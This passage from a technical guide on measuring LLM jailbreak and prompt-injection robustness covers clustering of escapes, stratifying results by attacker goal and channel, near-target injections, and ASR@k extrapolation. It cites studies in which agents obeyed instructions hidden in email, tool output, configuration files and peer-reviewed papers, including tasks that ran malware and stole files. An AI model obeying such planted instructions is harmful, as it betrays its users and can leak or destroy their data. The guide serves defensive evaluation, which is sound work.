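$$\text{pooled RBE} = \text{average RBE within prompts} + \text{information from knowing the prompt}$$

The last term measures how much the prompts differ from one another. The even and uneven versions of the email assistant both fail 10% of the time on average, so both have a pooled RBE of 0.469 bits if each failure is full compliance. In the even version, all of this comes from variation within prompts, but in the uneven version the same ten requests always fail, so all of it comes from differences between prompts. Whether small changes of wording can cross a refusal "boundary" depends on the variation within prompts.

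Heverin's published counts limit how much of GPT-4o's 0.293 bits can come from differences among rewordings of the same prompt. The 47 base prompts without an escape contribute nothing. Given the outcomes of the other 18, their average RBE can't exceed 0.75 bits, so the average over all 65 is at most 0.21. The remaining 0.085 bits or more comes from differences between prompts, although with only 25 variants per prompt, chance would produce some difference even if the prompts were identical. Reporting the number of refusals, partial answers and full answers for each base prompt lets readers calculate RBE and also see whether the model mostly refused or mostly answered.

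### How concentrated the escapes are

If every variant sent to GPT-4o had escaped independently with the same 4.37% probability, the share of base prompts with at least one escape would have been about

$$1 - (1 - 0.0437)^{25} \approx 0.67$$

That is about 44 of the 65 prompts, but Heverin found only 18. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives 74%, or 49 of 66 prompts, but the observed number was 21. The escapes are therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts. GPT-4o's 18 vulnerable prompts averaged about four escapes each, an escape rate of 16%, while the other 47 had none.

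Zhou and colleagues ran a similar check on five models, using five wordings of each request. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of requests got an unsafe answer to at least one wording. If the outcomes for the five wordings had been independent, the range would have been 26% to 58%.

This seems to conflict with Heverin's statement that "a small number of fragile prompts" did not drive the differences between output types. He bases the statement on generalized estimating equations, a form of regression for grouped data, with the variants of each base prompt as a group. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals in biological research, uses a related correction, which it says gives a sound estimate of the uncertainty even when outcomes within a group are correlated. The correction widens the margin of error where needed, but it does not reduce the influence of prompts with many escapes or test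 whether the result would hold without them. To test that, Heverin would have had to refit the regression without the most fragile prompts. If only one prompt asked for ransomware text, no statistical correction could separate the effect of the output type from the quirks of that prompt.

Clustering also makes the headline rates less certain than they would be with 1,625 independent runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of GPT-4o's 4.37% would be 0.5 percentage points. With the 71 escapes spread as evenly as possible over the 18 prompts, it would be about 0.9 points, and any less even spread would make it larger. The gap between the two models' escape rates is also 0.9 points, so chance could easily explain it, though a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise. Margins of error for this kind of test should come from resampling whole base prompts together with their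 variants. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* uses an even larger unit, resampling whole groups of related prompts.

### Starting only from refusals

The model had initially refused every base prompt in Heverin's study, so rewording could only move outcomes towards compliance. Screening on a single reply makes this worse, because a request that the model answers 30% of the time has a 70% chance of entering the set as "refused". The model will then probably answer it in some later trials, however the tester words it. The results show that the model answered some version of many refused requests, but they don't show that rewording makes a model less safe on average, because the design leaves out requests that the model would answer at first and refuse when reworded.

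Zhou and colleagues took 370 harmful requests, without selecting ones that models had refused. They sent each one in five forms (the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question) to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The average rate of unsafe answers barely changed with the form, and no single form drew the most unsafe answers from every model. Chinese translation raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 7.6% to 13.5%. Indirect questions cut DeepSeek-V3's from 18.9% to 6.8%.

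| Model | Unsafe answers to the original wording | Unsafe answers to at least one of the five forms | Safe on the original, unsafe on another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

The main part of Heverin's finding therefore holds without the selection. A test that uses one wording misses requests that are unsafe in another, even when the average across wordings stays the same. On average, a single form found 53% of the requests that any of the five forms exposed, and three forms found 85%. These percentages describe this set of forms, three of which relied on the same translation software, so a tester can't use them to decide how many rewordings are enough in general.

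Both studies tested GPT-4o. Among the requests that it handled safely in their original wording, about 7% got an unsafe answer in one of Zhou and colleagues' four other forms, and 28% got one with any of Heverin's 25 variants. These figures are hard to compare because Heverin used more variants, counted partial compliance as unsafe and asked mainly for malware.

Rewording can also make a model refuse a harmless request. Zhou and colleagues put 250 such requests through the same process, and 6% to 18% of them, depending on the model, were answered in the original wording but refused in another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a larger collection for measuring this, with 2,000 harmless requests and five rewordings of each. A team that measures only how often rewording gets past a refusal could train the assistant to refuse more of everything and count the result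 as an improvement.

### Separating wording from chance

Heverin reports no repeated runs of the unchanged base prompts. Larsen's models changed their answers between runs of the same prompt, so some of Heverin's escapes might have happened without any rewording. Repetition alone can produce many escapes. After checking Llama 2's answers by hand, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that about 42% of unchanged requests led to at least one successful jailbreak in 100 tries, somewhat below their judge model's figure.

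The figure of 28% still describes what someone might find by sending 25 rewordings of each request, since real users meet chance as well as wording. But it can't be credited to wording alone. For that, the tester also has to send each base prompt unchanged *V* times and subtract:

$$\text{effect of wording} = \text{share with an escape in } V \text{ rewordings} - \text{share with an escape in } V \text{ unchanged repeats}$$

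Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for two of their models at a temperature of 0. They ran every original request five times, and neither GPT-4o-mini nor DeepSeek-V3 gave an unsafe answer to any request it had first handled safely, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording. Rewording had led to unsafe answers for 9.2% of requests on GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% on DeepSeek-V3, so random variation in the models' output explains almost none of those failures. It would explain more at the higher temperatures many products use. Klerings and colleagues gave the original commands the same ten tries as the other forms, at each model's usual sampling settings, so extra attempts can't explain the gaps they found.

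To claim that one family is especially effective, a tester also needs a neutral rewording to compare it with. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%. Without the paraphrases, the first result would have looked like sensitivity to gender. All five of Heverin's families add or change something besides the wording, such as a role or a limit, so his design has no neutral comparison.

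Yang and colleagues also point out that a flip rate misses changes in probability that don't change the answer. If a rewording cuts the chance of a refusal from 95% to 85%, a single run will usually still produce a refusal. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* ran each rewording four times, which makes such shifts easier to detect.

### Rewordings that ask for less

Some of Heverin's rewordings change what the user is requesting. Abstraction pressure replaces a request for a procedure with a request for concepts, constraint insertion can limit the request to a non-operational description, and magnitude scaling can reduce the amount of detail requested. A model that refuses to write ransomware but explains in general terms what ransomware does may be applying its policy correctly, but under Heverin's coding that explanation can count as partial compliance.

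This objection applies less to the full-compliance results. Heverin reserves that label for replies that supply the requested item or enough detail to make it. GPT-4o produced such replies to 3.38% of its variants, and GPT-4.1 to 3.58%. The partial answers, 16 for GPT-4o and 28 for GPT-4.1, are more doubtful. If any base prompt's only escapes were partial answers, leaving those out would lower the share of base prompts with an escape.

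Zhou and colleagues used a judge model to check whether each variant kept the harmful intent of the original request. It rated the intent as preserved in 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of translations and 94.1% of mixed-language versions, but in only 82.4% of indirect questions. When they counted only the variants rated as preserving the intent, the share of requests that received an unsafe answer in at least one wording fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. They also scored every reply against the original harmful request, so a harmless answer to a softened question did not count as a failure. However, the same judge model rated both the intent and the replies, so misreading a request could affect both ratings.

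### Instructions hidden in data

All of Heverin's requests came from the user, so his results are evidence about jailbreaks but do not estimate how often an agent would obey an instruction hidden in an email. *INFUSE* (2026) tested indirect injection across many models and found that attackers succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, while no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. A tester would therefore find hardly any refused injections to use as base prompts.

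For prompt injection, the method has to start from an injection that the agent ignored rather than a request that the model refused. An escape is then a rewording that makes the agent act on the injection. None of the studies that reword injections follows this design exactly, but several measure how much the wording matters.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested a GPT-4o-mini agent on 20 tasks with an instruction hidden in a tool's output. A plainly worded instruction succeeded in 5 tasks, and one that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 15. Rashidi reports no statistically significant effect of wording, but compared each version only with one that appealed to authority, which succeeded in 12. Applying the same test directly to the plain and role versions gives a *p*-value of about 0.004, so wording probably did matter for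 this older model.

Rewording mattered less for Jev, the decision system from the previous section. *Decision Hijacking* rewrote each injected instruction in conversational language and also tried adding stock phrases that demand priority. In most cases, the probability Jev gave the attacker's option hardly changed. When it changed substantially, it usually fell, especially after the stock phrases.

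In *GitInject* (2026), where the agent read an attack determined whether it worked. The paper tested two attacks on a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one to make it approve a code change and one to make it leak an access token. Each attack was reworded ten times for each of two locations. All 20 rewordings succeeded from a configuration file that holds the project's standing instructions to the agent, and all 20 failed from the description of a proposed code change. Each rewording ran only once, on one model. Still, a tester who had tried only the description would have recorded 20 passes and missed that the agent obeyed the same attacks every time they came from the configuration file.

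## Breaking results down by goal, channel and consequence

Pooling the *GitInject* results across the two locations gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, which is not the rate at either location. Testers avoid this by sorting cases that share a stated feature into groups, called strata, and reporting each group separately.

### Choosing the strata

Useful strata reflect the ways attacks on a particular system can differ. The table lists seven features to consider, with examples for the email assistant.

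| Feature | Examples for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | Copy out a file, send a message in the worker's name, change a fact in a summary |
| Channel (where the text enters) | Body of an email, attachment, shared file, the user's own message |
| Position | Start or end of a long email; first or fifth document the assistant opens |
| Technique | False claim of authority, imitation of system formatting, claim that the user's task is already finished |
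| Language | English, the office's other languages, a mixture |
| Tools available | Read only, read and send, send after confirmation |
| Damage | None, embarrassment, loss of confidential files, loss of money |

Much of this list can come from the system's design. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google testing system that starts by listing the places where outsiders can put text, the tools that read those places and the tools that can do harm. It then runs tests that each combine a consequence, an injection method and an environment such as a calendar or mailbox. The resulting map separates confirmed weaknesses from combinations where the attack failed and combinations that haven't been tried.

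Dividing results by the attacker's goal may be more informative than dividing them by task. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports 3,000 injection trials on models that produce industrial compliance documents, with an overall success rate of 65.1%. The rate ranged only from 59.0% to 70.4% across six kinds of document task, but it varied more with the attacker's goal. Attacks that falsified the content succeeded 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the task, while attempts to extract data succeeded 61% to 71% of the time.

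To learn which feature matters, a tester has to change one at a time. If every attack through an attachment aims to steal files and every attack through an email body aims to alter a summary, the tester can't separate the effect of the channel from that of the goal. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) keeps the task, source, location and harmful outcome fixed and varies only the planted text. *ASPI* (2026) gives an agent the same malicious goal through a tool's output and through the answer to a clarifying question the agent asked. It also sends identical tool attacks at both stages of the work to separate the effect of the channel from that of the stage. Rashidi treats position similarly, with a separate success rate for each tool call that could carry the injection.

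### Hidden instructions to paper reviewers

A study of automated peer review shows how much an injection's position and wording can matter when its goal stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review 898 machine learning papers, with and without a hidden instruction to be favourable. A doctored font made the instruction look like a harmless notice to human readers, while software extracted the instruction itself. The researchers counted how often scores rose for papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10 without the injection.

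They varied the attack on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, using papers from a single conference.

| Version of the attack | Papers whose score rose | Papers that reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the paper | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| End of the first quarter | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| Middle | 58.2% | 48.1% |
| Bottom | 91.1% | 87.3% |
| Least effective of five wordings | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| Most effective of five wordings | 100% | 100% |

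Repeating the instruction three to nine times did not help the attacker. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 79 papers, so a figure of 58% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The 33-point gap between the middle and the bottom is therefore fairly reliable, and the 15-point gap between the top and the first quarter is less so. Each test changed one feature, so the results don't show whether a weak wording would work better at the bottom.

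The results also varied with the documents. The same attack raised GPT-4o-mini's score for 96.4% of low-scoring papers from NeurIPS 2022 but only 25.8% of those from ICLR 2025. A tester who used papers from only one of these conferences would have misjudged how vulnerable the model was on papers from the other.

Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its score for only 9% to 13% of papers, depending on the conference, but listed fewer criticisms for 38% to 41%. Li and colleagues compared one clean review with one injected review of each paper, so run-to-run variation could explain part of the drop in criticisms.

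### How the mix of tests sets the total

If stratum *s* makes up a share *w<sub>s</sub>* of the tests and has a failure rate *p<sub>s</sub>*, the overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_s w_s\,p_s, \qquad \sum_s w_s = 1$$

The tester chooses the weights, often without noticing, by deciding how many cases of each type to write. Heverin's results for GPT-4.1 included a 24% flip rate for ransomware text and 0% for malware code. Combining only those two types gives

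$$0.5 \times 24\% + 0.5 \times 0\% = 12\%$$

$$0.1 \times 24\% + 0.9 \times 0\% = 2.4\%$$

The model behaves the same way in both calculations. Anyone can lower the figure by adding more cases of the type that never fails.

A change in the mix of tests can also reverse a comparison between two releases. Suppose the old email assistant fails 20% of attachment tests and 2% of email-body tests, and the new one fails 16% and 1%. The new assistant is better on both, but if attachment tests made up 20% of the old test set and make up 50% of the new one, the overall failure rate rises from 5.6% to 8.5%. Comparing releases requires the same weights for both, or a separate comparison for each stratum.

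### Weights for accidents and for attacks

For accidental failures, it makes sense to weight each situation by how often it occurs in ordinary traffic. If 3% of the assistant's requests involve two contacts with the same first name, tests of that situation should carry 3% of the weight in an estimate of how often the assistant sends a file to the wrong person. The estimate can be used to predict how many such errors to expect in a month.

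Ordinary traffic says little about where an attacker will go. Perhaps one email in a thousand has an attachment in a rarely used format, but an attacker who finds that such attachments work can send nothing else. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, therefore define robustness by the weakest class of technique. If *R<sub>c</sub>* is the share of scenarios in which the system survives a determined attacker who uses only class *c*, then

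$$\text{robustness} = \min_{c \in C} R_c \;\le\; \min_{c \in S} R_c$$

where *C* contains all the classes and *S* only those that the tester tried. Leaving out a class can make the system look stronger than it is, but never weaker.

An automated attacker that chooses its own technique may not find the class of attack that the model resists least. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 attempts by an unrestricted attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could only use one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model survived in 36% of scenarios. The restricted attacker did better because it kept working on an approach that the unrestricted attacker had not exhausted.

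In tests with human attackers, the attackers' choices also weight the overall success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer screen. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could switch freely between scenarios and models, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. The 3.2% average is therefore weighted by where participants chose to spend their time. An attacker with one good method and one target could have a much higher or lower success rate.

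The stratum with the highest attack success rate is not always the most dangerous, because attackers also care about what they gain. Making an assistant send a harmless note would gain them little, even if it worked every time. A report should identify the stratum with the highest success rate and say what a successful attack there would allow. It should also list any stratum where a rare success would do severe damage.

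### Five hijacking tasks with one average

CAISI found both kinds of difference in its tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the version released in October 2024. The agent read data containing instructions to carry out one of five malicious tasks:

- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient;
- download and run a malicious program;
- send a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient;
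- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day;
- email out the user's five largest cloud files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often and others far less. Running the malicious program had a high success rate and serious consequences, since an attacker who can run code on the user's computer can do many other things. Stealing files had a low success rate, but CAISI advises developers not to dismiss it, because one success could be very damaging.

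The model is long out of date, so the 57% doesn't apply to current products. The average would have the same problem for a new model, as an invented example with three goals shows. The costs are what the company would lose from one successful attack.

| Attacker's goal | Success rate | Cost of one success | Expected cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless note | 90% | $10 | $9 |
| Send phishing emails to contacts | 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 |
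| Steal and delete files | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 |

The average success rate is 47%. If the developer trains the assistant never to send the harmless note, the average falls to 17%, but the expected cost of one attempt at each goal falls by only $9, from about $58,000. Halving the success rate for stealing files would lower the average by less than 2 percentage points but reduce the expected cost by $25,000. Real costs are much harder to estimate than these, and a team may be able to defend only a few broad grades of damage, but even those would stop the harmless note from dominating the result.

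A breakdown can only include goals that someone thought to test. AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI used, originally had no tasks for running an attacker's program, mass data theft or automated phishing. CAISI added all three and was often able to get the agent to carry them out.

### Goals close to the user's task

In most injection tests, the injected task is plainly unrelated to the user's request. An attacker may want something less conspicuous. Suppose the user asks for a public announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., and the planning notes contain an injected instruction to give the time as 11. An assistant that follows the instruction still writes the announcement, and most of it is correct.

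Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, call this near-target prompt injection. For each legitimate task, they generated a correct result and had a model propose small changes that would make it incorrect or harmful. Another model or a fixed rule checked that each change was a violation. They tested seven models on ten sets of language tasks, such as answering questions from a document, with three injections per task. For comparison, they used three injections with unrelated goals, such as advertising a product. All the attacks were fixed in advance and were the same for every model.

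The figures are ASR@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Near-target, incorrect | Near-target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
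| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Six of the seven models looked nearly immune to unrelated goals, but five of those six followed incorrect near-target instructions on 19% to 37% of tasks. Developers trained one of them, Meta-SecAlign-70B, specifically to resist injection. The models' ranking also depended on the type of goal. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower rate than Claude Opus 5 for unrelated goals but a higher rate for both near-target types. On a code-completion set, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 0% for unrelated goals and 56.6% for incorrect near-target ones.

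The pattern also held for agents. On AgentDojo, attack success rates were 1.5% to 5.9% for unrelated goals, 7.5% to 32.4% for incorrect near-target goals and 2.8% to 12.8% for harmful ones. This comparison is less direct because Gong and colleagues counted a near-target attack as successful when the agent made the specified tool call, but an unrelated attack had to change the simulated environment.

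The damage varies widely within the "incorrect" group. One banking example moves a scheduled payment by a day, which may hurt no one, but a wrong dose in a medical summary could kill someone. The model judge also makes some errors. In an audit of 300 language-task results, it agreed with a panel of three experts 91% to 93% of the time, so its errors are too few to explain a 30-point gap.

Tests of the email assistant should include near-target goals as a separate stratum. A test set containing only attempts to forward tax documents would miss the failure of an assistant that keeps the documents safe but reports the wrong bank account number from an invoice.

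### Many attacks, few techniques

Many successful attacks may come from a few techniques, so the number of attacks a tester finds does not measure how many different weaknesses those attacks exploit.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) studied what happens when developers train a model on attacks that an automated tool has found. Two existing tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

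The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked it on 40 new tasks with three methods not used in training. The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The most successful method against it worked 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the most successful method against the other model. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second training method, which imitates the model's behaviour on clean data, and with a second model. They also tested their own tool, PIPETTE, which receives an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique.

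| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 hijacked | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

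PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. Even the third, 19 against 11, has a *p*-value of about 0.1 on a standard exact test that treats the two groups as independent. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe tasks already known to be vulnerable rather than typical ones.

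The researchers attribute this to both older tools reusing a few techniques. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques, and measured how well that set explained attacks from another source. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. Both older tools reward variety, but only in wording, so RL-Hammer could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

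PIPETTE collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and training on its collection produced the strongest defence in every comparison, so these results do not show that finding more attacks is bad. The collections also differed in other ways, including how the tools sampled their attacks, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a larger collection is automatically better.

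Damianakis and Psounis propose reporting coverage next to the success rate. They use a published list of injection techniques, with 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and count an entry as covered if at least one attack of that kind succeeds. They cite results from *ASPIRE* in which a search that concentrated on known weaknesses had a higher success rate than one that looked for new ones (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct weaknesses (24 against 81).

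Coverage gives a technique that succeeded once by luck the same weight as one that always works, and the percentage depends on how finely the list divides techniques. High coverage of successful attacks reflects well on the tester, but it also means the system is vulnerable to many kinds of attack. For a system that resists nearly everything, it is more useful to record how many serious attempts were made in each category, including the categories with none.

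### The price of many strata

Five goals, four channels, three positions, six techniques and three languages make 1,080 combinations, and testing each one 40 times would take 43,200 runs. Most teams will have to test the main features separately and test full combinations only for cases that look dangerous.

Small groups also give unstable results. In a group of 40 runs, one changed outcome moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points. *DefenseComposer* (2026) notes that the same change moves its average over six types of attack by only 0.42 points, so a steady average can include unstable rates for individual types. In the peer-review study, Llama 3.3 70B raised its score for 100% of low-scoring papers from one conference and 37.5% from another. It had given low scores to only about ten papers from the first and eight from the second, so the 37.5% represents three papers. *How to Run Statistics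 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

Checking many strata also produces false alarms. Suppose a tester checks 20 strata with independent tests at the 5% level, meaning that each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If 20 strata all have a true failure rate of 5% and each gets 40 runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one will show five or more failures, a rate of 12.5% or higher. A team that reported this as the "worst stratum" would be reporting chance variation. The simplest check is to run fresh cases in that stratum, since a chance result will usually disappear. A tester can also set a stricter significance threshold. With 20 tests, a threshold of 0.25% keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but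 it makes real weaknesses easier to miss. Missing a weakness may be worse than running a second round of tests, so security teams have reason to prefer fresh cases.

Partial pooling is another remedy. It moves each stratum's rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the stratum has few runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents it as a middle course between treating all groups as the same and treating each one in isolation, and finds it most useful when group sizes are uneven. In a simple version, a stratum with *y<sub>s</sub>* failures in *n<sub>s</sub>* runs gets the estimate

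$$\hat{p}_s = \frac{n_s}{n_s + k}\cdot\frac{y_s}{n_s} + \frac{k}{n_s + k}\cdot m$$

Here *m* is the average rate across strata, and *k* sets how strongly the estimate moves towards it. A statistical model can estimate *k* from the data, and *k* is small when the strata really differ. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) works through a model of this type, called beta-binomial, for benchmarks in which one task has few questions.

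With *m* at 5% and *k* at 40, a stratum with 2 failures in 10 runs has a raw rate of 20% and a pooled estimate of 8%. A stratum with 80 failures in 400 runs has the same raw rate, but its pooled estimate is 18.6% because the larger number of runs gives the raw rate more weight.

The adjustment can hide a real weakness. If those 2 failures in 10 came from one, pooling would have understated the failure rate by more than half. Pooling also assumes that the strata are similar enough to inform one another, which is doubtful when one contains attacks through email and another contains attacks through a configuration file that the agent treats as trusted. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends formal validation when choosing between such models. Reports should show raw counts next to the pooled estimates so that readers can see where an estimate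 rests on ten runs.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that a pooling model can produce estimates for comparisons that the data barely support, but cannot supply missing evidence. For an untested channel, the formula returns the average of the tested channels.

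## Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

An attacker who fails to hijack the email assistant can send another email. Most success rates broken down by goal or channel describe a single attempt, so they understate how often a persistent attacker will succeed. The size of the gap depends on whether the weak cases are concentrated or spread out, and on whether the attacker learns from each failure.

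### Success within *k* attempts

ASR@*k* counts a goal as met if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If goal *i* has the same chance *p<sub>i</sub>* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for *n* goals

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

When *k* is 1, ASR@*k* is the average of the *p<sub>i</sub>*. For any larger *k*, it also depends on how the *p<sub>i</sub>* are distributed, so it can't be calculated from the one-attempt rate alone. The even and uneven versions of the email assistant both have an ASR@1 of 10%, but ASR@25 is 93% for the even version and 10% for the uneven one.

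Published figures often mix these quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because it usually refers to the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. Allowing more attempts at each goal can therefore raise the rate. They liken comparing rates based on different numbers of attempts to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

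Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B. The first, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searched for 500 steps to find a string of characters to add to each request, and the researchers then sampled one reply. The second, Generation Exploitation, left the request unchanged and varied the sampling settings. It drew 8 replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The reported success rates were 0.31 for the first method and 0.89 for the second, and the original researchers concluded that the second was more effective. But a request with a 1% chance of success per reply will succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time. A fairer test would have counted the first method as successful if any of 392 strings from its search had worked.

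Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests at each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made success less likely for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small one. A 2% chance per reply gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 replies.

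They also asked whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the original request. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request. Against Llama 2 7B, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, and most of the others on fewer than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the original requests unchanged 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got a success rate of 83%.

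The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little. The model is also old, and many of the 160 requests were never harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). Still, anyone who reports a best-of-50 result for a new attack should also report the result of 50 plain repeats.

### How success grows when requests differ

To estimate ASR@*k* for large *k*, a tester needs to describe how the *p<sub>i</sub>* vary. Testers often use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). When α is well below 1, many requests have a chance of success close to zero and a few have a high one.

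Weak requests tend to fail early, so the requests that remain after several attempts are stronger than average. Under the Beta model, a request that has survived *j* attempts has a chance of α/(α + β + *j*) of failing on the next one. Multiplying the chances of survival gives the share of requests that survive all *N* attempts:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

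Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When *N* is large, the last fraction is close to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, which leads to the approximation

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive this formula as part of a method they call SABER. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values they use in a simulation. The average one-attempt rate is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, and Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, so

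$$\text{ASR@}100\approx 1-1.69\times 100^{-0.4}\approx 0.73$$

$$\text{ASR@}1000\approx 1-1.69\times 1000^{-0.4}\approx 0.89$$

The table compares these results with the exact Beta formula and with a system in which every request has the same 9.1% chance.

| Attempts per request | Every request equally weak | Beta model, exact | Beta model, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | Not usable |
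| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

The approximation is poor for small *N* and gives a negative rate for a single attempt. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing *N* with *N* + β + (α − 1)/2, which brings the figure for ten attempts back to 40.7%.

In this example, an attacker succeeds on only 9% of requests with one attempt, but on nearly three quarters with 100. Progress then slows. Each further tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of requests on which every attempt has failed to about 40% of what it was. If 100 attempts on a request have failed, the next has only a 0.4% chance of succeeding.

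### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. They used three automated jailbreak methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination they ran 100 attempts per request, estimated α from the number of successes on each request, and projected forward from the measured ASR@100:

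$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}100)\left(\frac{100}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts differed from the measured results by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Its largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the measured figure was 88.6%. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, was off by an average of 12.04 points, because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts an estimated rate of zero and so predicts that the request will never succeed.

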